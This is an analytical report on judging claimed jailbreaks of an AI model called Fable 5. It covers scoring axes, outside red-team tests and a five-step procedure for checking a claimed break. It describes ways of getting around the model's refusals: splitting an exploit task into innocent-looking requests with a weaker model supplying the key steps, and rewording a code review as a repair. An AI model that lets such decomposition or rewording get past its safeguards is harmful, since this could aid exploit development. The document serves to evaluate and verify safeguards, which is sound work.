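A moving baseline, which compares a break with the tools attackers already have, makes sense for judging what an attacker gains today. But if two developers' models leak the same dangerous information, each developer can truthfully claim that its own leak adds no harm, since an attacker could get the information from the other model. If developers excused one another this way, scores would fall while the total danger rose. A grader could avoid this by also reporting the gain over tools that would remain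 available if every other developer's safeguards worked. Every grade also needs a date because the baseline changes over time.

CNAS had proposed a different set of axes on June 26, before the controls ended. It would score how many kinds of requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how widely people can obtain the technique, which roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth axis, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent tasks, and Anthropic has no separate axis for it. More importantly, CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency repeat each attack and try it on other companies' models. This is better for serious cases, although the Fable 5 dispute shows that a government can have its own reasons for wanting a particular result.

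### Claims since the relaunch

New claims appeared within days. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) repeated online rumors and an X thread in which the researcher Vitto Rivabella reported another successful jailbreak. The thread may have been accurate, but it left readers with the same problem as Pliny's screenshots. FAR.AI's random search that month found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

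Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many reports came in or how Anthropic graded them.

The September system card contains a more useful record. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to produce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and rejected or played down all 11.

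In one of the 11 sessions, Fable 5 had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into harmless-looking requests and never shown Fable 5 the target. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

Anthropic writes that it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5's help. It tested a similar claim in June but reports no test here. It could give the weaker model the same tasks and the same human help, but none of Fable 5's output. Success in all four cases would mean that Fable 5 contributed nothing essential, while failure would mean that Fable 5 helped to build an exploit even though each request looked innocent. Anthropic's account also doesn't place any of the 11 sessions on the CJS scale, although this would have been a good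 chance to try it.

Two other outside tests were more favorable. The company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or borderline questions, both borderline. It also got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code, but not to produce working exploits.

Anthropic no longer counts finding flaws in source code as a break. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic therefore allowed the activity at the center of the June dispute within three months, which supports Moussouris's view that it was ordinary defensive work. The change also makes Fable 5.1's record hard to compare with Fable 5's, because some results that counted against Fable 5 are now acceptable.

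Anthropic's headline claim also changed, from no *universal* jailbreaks in June to no evidence of a *critical* one in September. The four axes were the same as in the draft. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took an expert months to find might not qualify, so the September claim could be true in some cases where the June claim would be false.

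### How to check a claimed break

A journalist with a screenshot and a government with a confidential report can both use the following procedure, though the journalist will need help with some steps.

1. Identify the model. Record the version, the time and the way the person reached it, and ask the developer to confirm from its logs which model wrote each answer. If the attack used several models, keep their outputs apart. A developer that denies the answer came from its model should say which model it did come from.

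2. Repeat the attack in at least ten fresh chats on the same version, and count the successes. Make the same request plainly as well. If the model answers the plain request, the trick wasn't needed and no safeguard failed. Amazon's researchers did make the plain request first, which is why their finding deserved attention. If the developer has already patched the model, it should let a trusted outsider test the old version.

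3. Compare with weaker models and ordinary tools, giving each the same number of tries and the same amount of human help. Include some tasks that the weaker models are known to fail, since a comparison on easy tasks can't detect an advantage. When an attack combines two models, run the weaker one alone.

4. Grade blind. Remove the models' names, mix the answers with those from the weaker models, and add a few that experts have already judged. The graders should have no stake in the result and should write down what counts as dangerous before they read anything. Two experts should grade each answer independently.

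5. State how far the break reaches. Say which safeguard failed, what the attacker gained, how much work it took and what the test left open.

For Amazon's finding, the public evidence supports a statement like this:

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but revealed flaws when researchers asked it to repair the code. In Anthropic's own test, weaker models could find the same flaws and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The researchers' result shows that users could get around one refusal by rewording a request, but not that they could get the model to carry out an attack. No published test has established whether the same method would have revealed flaws that weaker models can't find.
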